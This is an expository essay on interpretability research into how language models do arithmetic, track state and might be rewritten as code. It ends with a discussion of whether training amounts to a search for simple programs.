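A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix. They propose that the model adds by rotating around these circles, much as small networks do for modular addition. To compute 36 + 59 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is 36°, the model would add 216° for 36 and 324° for 59. The sum is 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The circle with period 100 gives the rough size of the answer, and the circles with shorter periods make it precise.

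Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with a different first number, then inserting the helix fitted for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real internal state. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the flexibility of the fit alone doesn't explain the result.

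In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs turn that into an answer. About 1% of the neurons are enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with waves fitted to *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* preserved roughly three quarters of the performance.

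Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one, so their evidence for the intermediate value is better than their evidence for the algorithm. The Pizza networks show that a model that represents numbers as circles can add them in more than one way. The sum's helix also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since it finds that models can come to represent numbers similarly and still differ fundamentally in functional structure.

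### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the same sum, 36 + 59, through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They mapped how these features affect one another, then checked the main connections by changing features in the real model.

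They found two parallel paths for adding 36 and 59. One is approximate and adds something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other is exact but covers only the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so this method always works if the estimate is off by less than five, and it never needs a carry. This fits Sutter, Yao and colleagues' finding that removing a supposed carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B hardly affected two-digit addition.

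When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method, including that it had "carried the 1". But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding comes from whatever proved useful during gradient descent. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about the program in its weights.

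The step for "6 plus 9" is also active outside arithmetic exercises, such as when Haiku predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). Replacing this step with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998, which would not happen if the step were a rule memorised for one kind of sum.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they don't report what share of Haiku's additions the two paths explain.

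### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. Viewed alone, a neuron that is active for even sums looks like a heuristic, but together with neurons for other periods, it supplies one coordinate of the sum on the helix. Haiku's last-digit path has the same function as the circle with period 10, and its approximate path has that of the line and the largest circle.

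*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle and could have moved six steps around it. When the researchers transferred the relevant part of the model's internal state from a question about months to an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never named a month. Transfers in the other direction produced the right month about as often as the model does normally. The sum is therefore an intermediate value that several tasks use, and changing it changes the answer predictably.

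Only 28 neurons in one layer, 0.2% of its MLP, perform most of this computation. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's place on the circle for that period. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer left it at 86%. Without the two neurons for odd and even, the model shifted probability to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

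For small sums in this model, the description "find the sum's place on several circles, then read off the number" is shorter than a list of neuron patterns and predicts more. It also passes the test of shared intermediate values, which we would not expect from Nikankin and colleagues' description of unordered, independent rules. Its coverage is weaker because it concerns only numbers that fit into one token. It also doesn't settle how models handle other operations. For multiplying by 1.5 and for whole-number division in GPT-J, the helix worked less well than general-purpose directions that capture the most variation.

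Feucht and colleagues don't assume that the same mechanism exists in other models, and they haven't worked out how Llama converts 14 into February. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that exact computation and heuristics may coexist in one model.

### Carrying across longer numbers

Long numbers span several tokens, so a model that writes them from left to right faces the carry problem that Zhou and colleagues avoided by reversing the answer. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models guess the carry from only the next column to the right. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units produce a carry, but the heuristic ignores the units column. It should get the first digit right 97% of the time with two numbers and 88% with four, because more column totals are then ambiguous.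 The heuristic also accounts for how accuracy falls in Mistral and Gemma models as the number of operands grows.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain such errors differently in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and found that its internal states vary smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. They propose that the model estimates the potential with random noise. If the true value is 0.98, a little noise can push the estimate past 1, making the digit one too high. Errors did concentrate near whole-number values of the potential, where the carry changes.

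Errors alone can't easily separate the two explanations, because both predict mistakes when a column adds up to 9. The heuristic is unreliable in these cases, and the carry potential lies between 0.9 and 1.1, where noise is most likely to cause an error. In Qwen3-4B, at least, the internal evidence favours a continuous estimate. Small probes could often read the correct digit from the model's state even when it wrote the wrong one, and Wen and colleagues used the internal signals to correct many of its mistakes. A noisy estimate of the right quantity is closer to an algorithm than to a collection of rules, although it fails in a way that the school method doesn't.

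Transformers can learn to carry correctly in arithmetic. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add numbers with many digits and verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases. The small multiplication network in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) learned an explicit carry step when its training data had a space before each digit of the answer. The paper suggests that large pretrained models lack such a step because their training data never required systematic carrying.

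### Shortcuts through step-by-step processes

Carrying is one example of a process in which each step depends on the last. In general, a finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the next input:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

A transformer could simulate an automaton by using one layer per step, but it usually has far fewer layers than its input has tokens. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution that gives exactly the right states at every input length, with a depth that grows more slowly than the length.

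A transformer can find the final state of a lamp after a sequence of the commands "on", "off", "toggle" and "wait" by merging neighbouring commands, without tracking the lamp after each one. For example, "off, toggle" is the same as "on", and "toggle, toggle" is the same as "wait". Each round of merging halves the number of commands, so eight commands take three rounds and a hundred take seven. Liu and colleagues prove that this method works for every finite automaton. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers for inputs of any length, namely those that can be built from counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. Tracking every possible reordering of five objects requires more layers as the input grows, unless two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

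The researchers then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including the five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The training data included at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so the networks hadn't memorised the answers. For an automaton that moves left and right between two walls, some attention heads located the nearest wall, as in the researchers' hand-made solution. The researchers did not work out in general which shortcuts the networks had learned.

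The shortcuts broke when the inputs changed:

- For odd and even numbers of 1s, accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and the networks failed on counts they had rarely or never seen.
- On longer sequences, accuracy dropped sharply for this task and for nested brackets. Shifting positions at random during training helped but did not solve the problem.

The LSTM, an older type of network that does process the input step by step, stayed perfect on these tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first failure comes from the counting program from the ALTA experiments, which fails on counts that training didn't cover. Counting is a valid algorithm rather than a heuristic, but it adds a variable, the count, that the original process doesn't have. Merging commands would avoid this weakness, but seven rounds of merging can cover at most 128 commands.

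Language models can learn the merging method. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow objects through a series of swaps, and the models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One closely resembles the merging method. The other first rules out some of the possible orders by using an easily computed property, whether the overall reordering is odd or even, and then merges. But when Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, presented such tasks as computer code with occasional printed values, transformers still failed where some step-by-step networks succeeded. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that transformers can often avoid the problem in ordinary text by looking back and retrieving what they need instead of keeping track of it.

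A model can also write out its intermediate states, so that it works step by step instead of using a shortcut. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this while favouring recent tokens, and the networks then generalised to longer sequences. Current models do this with mixed success. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each with 1,000 room swaps to follow by reasoning alone. Three models got all five documents right, and five got at most one.

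## How much of a language model has been rewritten as code

Adding two numbers is a tiny part of what a language model does. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq (2024) asked for a sketch of Python code that could talk, and that a person could write without leaving the hard part to gradient descent. He compared himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a modern car. An explanation of the combustion engine would help the scholar much more than a list of every plate and cable.

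Ryan Greenblatt replied that it wasn't obvious such a sketch exists. He guessed that something close to it does, but that it would be disappointing and mostly unilluminating. He thought there might also be an extremely complex description that would be illuminating to anyone who could understand all of it. Roger Dearnaley suggested starting with models trained on TinyStories, a set of very simple children's stories, and expected even these to decompile into tens or hundreds of megabytes of spaghetti code. Another commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, asked what would count as success: how much worse than the model the code could be, on how wide a range of text, and in how many lines.

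### Attention patterns as Python functions

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had one language model write code for the attention heads of others. They studied BERT, the smallest GPT-2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Llama model with 3 billion, which have 1,664 heads between them. For each head, they

1. ran the model on TinyStories and recorded the head's attention weights;
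2. gave a summary of the strongest weights to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of predicted weights;
3. showed Claude the sentences on which the function did best and worst, and asked for one revision;
4. compared the head with all the programs written for the same model and kept the best match.

The functions could use standard language-processing libraries, so they could depend on grammar as well as position. The full set of functions cost about $150.

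The score for a match is the overlap between the real table of weights, $A$, and the predicted one, $\hat{A}$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat{A})=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose an attention head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Adding up the smaller of the two values for each token gives 0.8, and adding up the larger gives 1.2. The overlap is therefore 0.8/1.2, or 67%, although the program puts 80% of the attention in the right place.

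The overlap averaged 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama when the best program was used for each head. An appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The fit was much worse for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens.

These averages are less impressive than they sound, because many heads attend mostly to the first token of the text. Such heads are often called attention sinks, and they seem to attend there when there is nothing useful to copy. A head that always puts 82% of its attention on the first token would have an overlap of 69% with a one-line program that attends only to that token. Programs like this are the best match for a substantial fraction of heads in GPT-2, and they dominate the early layers. Hayes and colleagues remark that many of the high-scoring programs aren't particularly complex.

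For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. The programs written for the heads themselves had an average overlap of only 46% and 28%, respectively. This could suggest that a few general programs describe many heads, but it also means that the program Claude wrote to explain a particular head was nearly always worse than another program in the shared library.

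### Running the model with the programs in place

A program can be tested more directly by using its predictions in place of the head's attention weights while the model runs. Hayes and colleagues did this, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15.

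Whether a 0.15 increase in loss is small depends on how hard it is to lower the loss by that much. In another post, Bushnaq suggests converting such increases into training compute by asking how much less compute would have produced an equally bad model. For example, if a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2, then raising the loss by 0.15 is like training the model with less than a fifth of the compute.

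In GPT-2 and Llama, deleting the heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs at every level tested, so the programs do capture something the models use. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement did about equally well until roughly a quarter of the heads were deleted or replaced. Programs from the wrong category did far worse than either, raising perplexity by over 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. However, even a head that normally does very little can do a lot of harm once a wrong program makes it copy from all over the sentence.

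The models' scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks held up when programs replaced 30–40% of their attention heads. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. It's hard to agree, because removing the same heads gave nearly the same scores until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were missing. If removing a head barely changes the score, the benchmark can't show whether a program describes that head.

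Even a perfect program of this kind covers only half of an attention head, because the model's own value and output matrices still determine what the head copies. The MLPs also remain unchanged.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known case where researchers have described both halves. These heads run the short program that Huang and colleagues extracted for copying, which predicts the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for them in 34 language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

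The researchers measured in-context learning broadly, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gap widened abruptly early in training, in the same short period when induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads, showed no abrupt increase. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, the one-layer models improved as well.

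In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads removed most of the in-context learning. For the largest models, the only evidence was that the heads and in-context learning appeared together. The short program describes the heads well on repeated text, but some of them also did things it does not cover, such as matching a phrase with its translation in another language.

### Models trained to have few connections

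Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make whole computations readable, including the MLPs. They trained new models on Python code rather than analyzing an existing one. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

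They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token. They held everything outside the circuit at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same loss on general code. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

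The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One channel detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. In RASP, this step would take one `select` and one `aggregate`.

The circuit for lists is more informative because it fails in a way that the researchers could predict. The model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over the text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.2:

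| List so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, short | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Nested, short | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Nested, long | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues expected long lists to dilute the average in this way, and the full model did make the mistake. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar method. The program description was useful here because it predicted errors on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find it.

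They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The descriptions also cover only what the components do on these tasks. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which do something else.

A bigger limitation is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in ordinary ones. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with learned maps between the two. In a result they call preliminary, changing the "type of quotation mark" channel in the sparse model and mapping the change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more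 likely to write the other mark.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually. The same was not true of an ordinary model, Pythia-70m.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition aims for something similar without training a new model. It writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler components,

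$$W = W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_n$$

and looks for a split in which any given input needs only a few of them. Removing the rest should then leave the output for that input unchanged. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version of the method in 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey another later that year. Both papers demonstrated it on toy networks.

Bushnaq starts from the weights because different parts of a network may read the same vector in different ways. He imagines a model that represents a thousand animals, each as a combination of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Circuits that retrieve facts about elephants read the "elephant" direction, while circuits that deal with size in general, for houses as well as animals, read the "size" direction.

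Suppose a researcher describes the vector as a list of animals. The elephant circuits look simple, but a circuit that reads size seems to have a thousand small connections, one per animal. If the researcher lists attributes instead, the size circuit looks simple but an elephant circuit has fifty connections, so no single list of variables makes both look simple. Splitting the weights into circuits first would reveal both kinds of direction, because each circuit's weights show what it reads. Bushnaq suspects that real models are often like this, but the example is hypothetical.

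### The return to single neurons

In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, Bushnaq also rejects the idea that neurons are a network's elementary variables. For several years, most of the field agreed with him. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

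Researchers trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a few active features from a very long list. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting a good autoencoder at a single layer usually makes a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Common scores understate this damage. In Greenblatt's example, a model's loss is 2 normally, 3 with the autoencoder and 13 with that layer's state wiped out. The autoencoder scores 91% because it recovers 10 of the 11 points, even though a rise in loss from 2 to 3 is enormous.

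In 2026, several groups argued that the neurons had been readable all along. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a computation takes no more MLP neurons than autoencoder features. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the early examples of mixed neurons and now thinks that he and others misread them. He argues that a neuron's functions usually develop from one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

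Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these outputs have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He warns that the numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. The second choice matters a great deal, because only someone who knows the history would count "do it yourself" and "iy" as one job.

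The companion paper has firmer tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every run, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only that description, a second model could

- tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy;
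- predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off;
- write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Telling relevant text from random text is fairly easy. The 73% figure is better evidence because the prediction replaces the neuron, much as Hayes and colleagues' programs replace attention patterns. But only one neuron is replaced at a time, and the errors could build up if thousands were replaced together. The descriptions are also in English, so running them requires another language model.

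In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in unrelated prompts, some about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and others about who wrote the fourth Gospel. They also found that many neurons usually contribute to recalling a fact, so understanding one neuron explains only a small part of how the model recalls it.

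A description that lists a model's active neurons gets longer as models grow, which is a problem even if every entry is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

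### What share has a checked description

Estimates of how much of a language model we understand differ by a factor of thousands. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood share of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% don't necessarily contradict each other, because one can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network combines it with other neurons. For example, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important arithmetic neurons to patterns before other researchers found how such neurons work together to add.

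The share of a language model that someone has replaced with code is small. A program that computes a head's attention pattern replaces only that head's query and key matrices. In the smallest GPT-2, these matrices hold about 14 million of the 124 million parameters across all heads, or 11%. Replacing the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads therefore removes about 3% of the parameters, and the rest of the model still has to run.

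The share is even smaller if we count the parts of a verified mechanism. The 28 neurons that perform most of the computation for addition in Llama 3.1 8B are about 0.006% of its MLP neurons. Another measure is the number of behaviours explained. Gao and colleagues explained three of their 20 tasks by hand, in models built for the purpose, and each task was a choice between two tokens.

Some of the largest teams no longer make a complete description their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with more direct uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, where investigating and monitoring misbehaving models had become more urgent.

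Bushnaq's standard was code that can talk. None of these studies produced a program that can continue ordinary text, even text as simple as a children's story, without the model's weights, so by that standard no part of a language model has yet been rewritten as code.

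## Whether training searches for simple programs

Researchers have rewritten only a small part of any language model as code, but some think that training fills these models with programs, most of which nobody can read yet. Zach Furman makes this case at length in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026). He says the idea is already common among researchers at leading AI companies, though not in machine learning as a whole, and he presents it as a hypothesis that hasn't yet been stated precisely.

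His argument rests on three premises:

1. Trained networks contain procedures that combine simple parts.
2. Among the procedures that fit the training data, training tends to find simple ones.
3. Real tasks tend to have simple solutions, so a simple procedure that fits the training data usually works on new data as well.

The last premise is about the world, and Furman accepts that it needs its own explanation. A learner that favours simple programs would do badly on patterns that have no short description.

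### Solomonoff induction

The hypothesis takes its idea of perfect learning from Ray Solomonoff, who worked out in the 1960s how to predict a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, write the probability of a string of binary digits $z$ as

$$M(z)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=z*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum is over all programs $p$ whose output on a universal computer $U$ begins with $z$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight.

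Suppose the digits so far are 010101 and only three programs exist, with invented lengths:

| Program | Length (bits) | Weight | Fits the data? | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat "01" forever | 8 | 1/256 | Yes | 0 |
| Print "010101", then 1s forever | 12 | 1/4,096 | Yes | 1 |
| Print 0s forever | 6 | 1/64 | No | – |

The data rule out the shortest program. Of the other two, the first has 16 times the weight of the second, so the next digit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%.

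This method comes with a strong guarantee. Let $P$ be any rival method of prediction that a program of $\ell$ bits can carry out. The sum for $M$ includes that program, so $M(z)$ is at least $2^{-\ell}P(z)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 M(z)\le -\log_2 P(z)+\ell$$

The left side is the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor over the whole sequence. It can therefore exceed the total loss of a predictor with a 1,000-bit program by at most 1,000 bits, even over a billion digits, wherever the digits come from.

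The guarantee has two weaknesses. First, a program's length depends on the choice of universal computer, which changes all lengths by up to a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters when there are a billion digits, but it can change the answer when there are only a hundred. Second, nobody can run the method, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever produce its next digit. Even simplified versions take exponential time. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning achieves something similar with a practical amount of computation, using a completely different method.

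### What counts as a program

Furman defines a program as a composition of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. The earlier circuit for the parity of ten digits fits this definition. Each of its nine gates needs a table of only four rows, or 36 rows in all, while a single piece that read all ten digits would need 1,024. The limit on inputs separates a program from a lookup table. The values may be continuous.

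The definition can't apply to a transformer's raw operations, since a single neuron in the smallest GPT-2 takes 768 numbers as input. Furman means an "effective program" that training creates within the architecture. He compares the architecture to an FPGA, a chip with a general grid of logic parts that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The weights correspond to the configuration, which determines the circuit while the grid stays the same.

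This definition doesn't require a program to be short or general, though. Friedman and colleagues' readable networks learned only compositions of small pieces, and one of these was a long sorting program that relied on heuristics. Furman's first premise could therefore be true of every network and still explain very little about generalisation. Most of the explanation has to come from the claim that training favours simple programs.

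### Evidence for compositional procedures

The modular addition network is one of Furman's two main examples. The other is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues examined in *Zoom In* (2020). Its early neurons respond to edges and textures, its middle neurons to parts such as wheels and windows, and its late neurons to whole objects. The connections between layers follow the same order. For example, a neuron for dog heads gets its input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors help detect wheels, faces and buildings.

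Furman says these cases prove that networks can learn such procedures but don't show whether they usually do, so he adds indirect evidence from mathematics. To approximate any smooth function of $d$ inputs with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, a broad class of methods needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters, where $r$ measures how smooth the functions are. With 100 inputs, $r = 2$ and an error of 0.1, that is about 10⁵⁰ parameters. Networks handle images with a million inputs, so the functions they learn must have some special structure.

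Results known as depth separations suggest that this structure may be composition. Two neurons can compute a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls in a straight line back to 0. Applying this function ten times in a row produces a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces, which a network with ten layers can compute with 20 neurons. A network with a single hidden layer gets at most one bend from each neuron, so it needs at least 1,023 neurons to compute the same zigzag.

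Depth clearly helps with functions like the zigzag, but mathematicians invented the zigzag to show this, and nobody has proved that a task like recognising a dog resembles it. These theorems also concern what a network could represent. Gradient descent may never find a small network for a task even if one exists, as ALTA's compiled parity network illustrates.

Another argument is based on similarities between separately trained networks. Researchers can often convert one vision network's internal states into another's with a linear map, even when the architectures differ. Early layers also develop edge filters like those in the primate visual cortex. Furman suggests that the networks are similar because training finds the same few good programs.

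But similar states are only weak evidence of similar programs. The Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles, yet they combine them differently. One of Furman's examples is CLIP, a model that gives a photograph of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" nearby vectors, but it was trained to do this. He also concedes that the similarity might come from gradient descent, which may lead networks to the same solutions whether or not those are the best.

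### Evidence for a bias towards simplicity

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs from ten categories, and the classifiers generalised well to new images. When they replaced every training label with a random one and retrained the same networks, the networks still learned the training labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new images.

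These networks had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set, so limited capacity can't be why they generalised from the true labels. Furman's explanation is that a fairly simple program maps photographs to their true labels, and training finds it. No simple program maps them to random labels, so training has to find something like a lookup table instead.

The experiment fits this account well but doesn't show that it is the right one. A method that learns no program, and just gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, also fits random labels perfectly and does better than chance when trained on true ones.

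Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured the bias more directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Their networks read seven binary digits and answered 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 answers fully describes the function a network computes, and about 3 × 10³⁸ such strings exist. The researchers judged a function's complexity by how far its string could be compressed.

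Networks with random weights computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, but the probability of any particular function falls at about the same rate. Without this bias, almost all random networks would compute complex functions. Starting from larger random weights weakened the bias. Networks that started this way still fitted the training data, but they generalised much worse when the target function was simple.

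This is good evidence for a simplicity bias, at least in small networks. It is better evidence than the random-label experiment because the bias was changed while the task stayed fixed. But a bias towards simple functions doesn't show whether training prefers one program to another that computes the same function. The counting and flipping programs for parity, for example, compute the same function, so they have the same string of answers and the same complexity on this measure.

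In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed a mechanism that does distinguish between procedures. They suppose that a network can solve a task either by memorising or by a general method. Weight decay favours the more efficient of the two, meaning the one that needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. The general method takes longer to learn, which would explain the delay in grokking.

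Memorising also gets more expensive as the training set grows, while the general method costs the same. Suppose that memorising costs 2 units of squared weight per example and the general method costs 1,000 units in all. Memorising is then cheaper below 500 examples and dearer above. This led Varma and colleagues to two predictions that nobody had tested:

- A network that has already learned the general method should lose it if training continues on too few examples. They observed this and called it ungrokking.
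- Near the critical number of examples, where the two ways cost about the same, a network might improve late but only partly. They observed this too.

Few accounts of generalisation have predicted new behaviour so successfully. The results also fit the comparison with Solomonoff induction, since a table of a few examples can be shorter than a general program. But efficiency here means small weights, and nobody has shown that small weights correspond to short programs in general. The explanation also depends on weight decay, and some networks grok without it. Furman himself says it is unclear how far the explanation extends beyond this setting.

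In the ALTA experiments, the trained networks behaved more like the counting program than the flipping program, even though the flipping program has far fewer rules. This counts against one version of the second premise. But counting needs fewer layers, so it may be simpler in another sense. Studies have measured simplicity by the number of rules, the number of layers, the compressed size of the answers, the size of the weights and the lines of RASP-L, and these measures can disagree. The claim that training favours simple programs can therefore be tested only if researchers choose the measure before seeing the result.

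A universal preference for simplicity may not be enough to explain generalisation either. One commenter on Furman's post pointed out that the choice of architecture and the addition of altered copies of the training images both affect how well a network generalises, which suggests that networks also need assumptions suited to the task.

### Whether "program" adds anything

Program synthesis is an established field that builds tools for generating code from specifications or examples. A commenter with a doctorate from a laboratory in that field found little in Furman's post beyond the idea that programs are fancy curves. The commenter noted that people who evolve programs by computer already say that learning programs is generalised curve fitting.

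Furman replied that he was making the opposite claim. Every program computes a function, so searching for a program is trivially a search for a function. It is much less obvious that a method that looks like curve fitting behaves like a search for simple programs. Polynomial regression doesn't, because it limits the answer to polynomials in advance. A deep network could represent almost any efficient computation, yet training still finds one that works.

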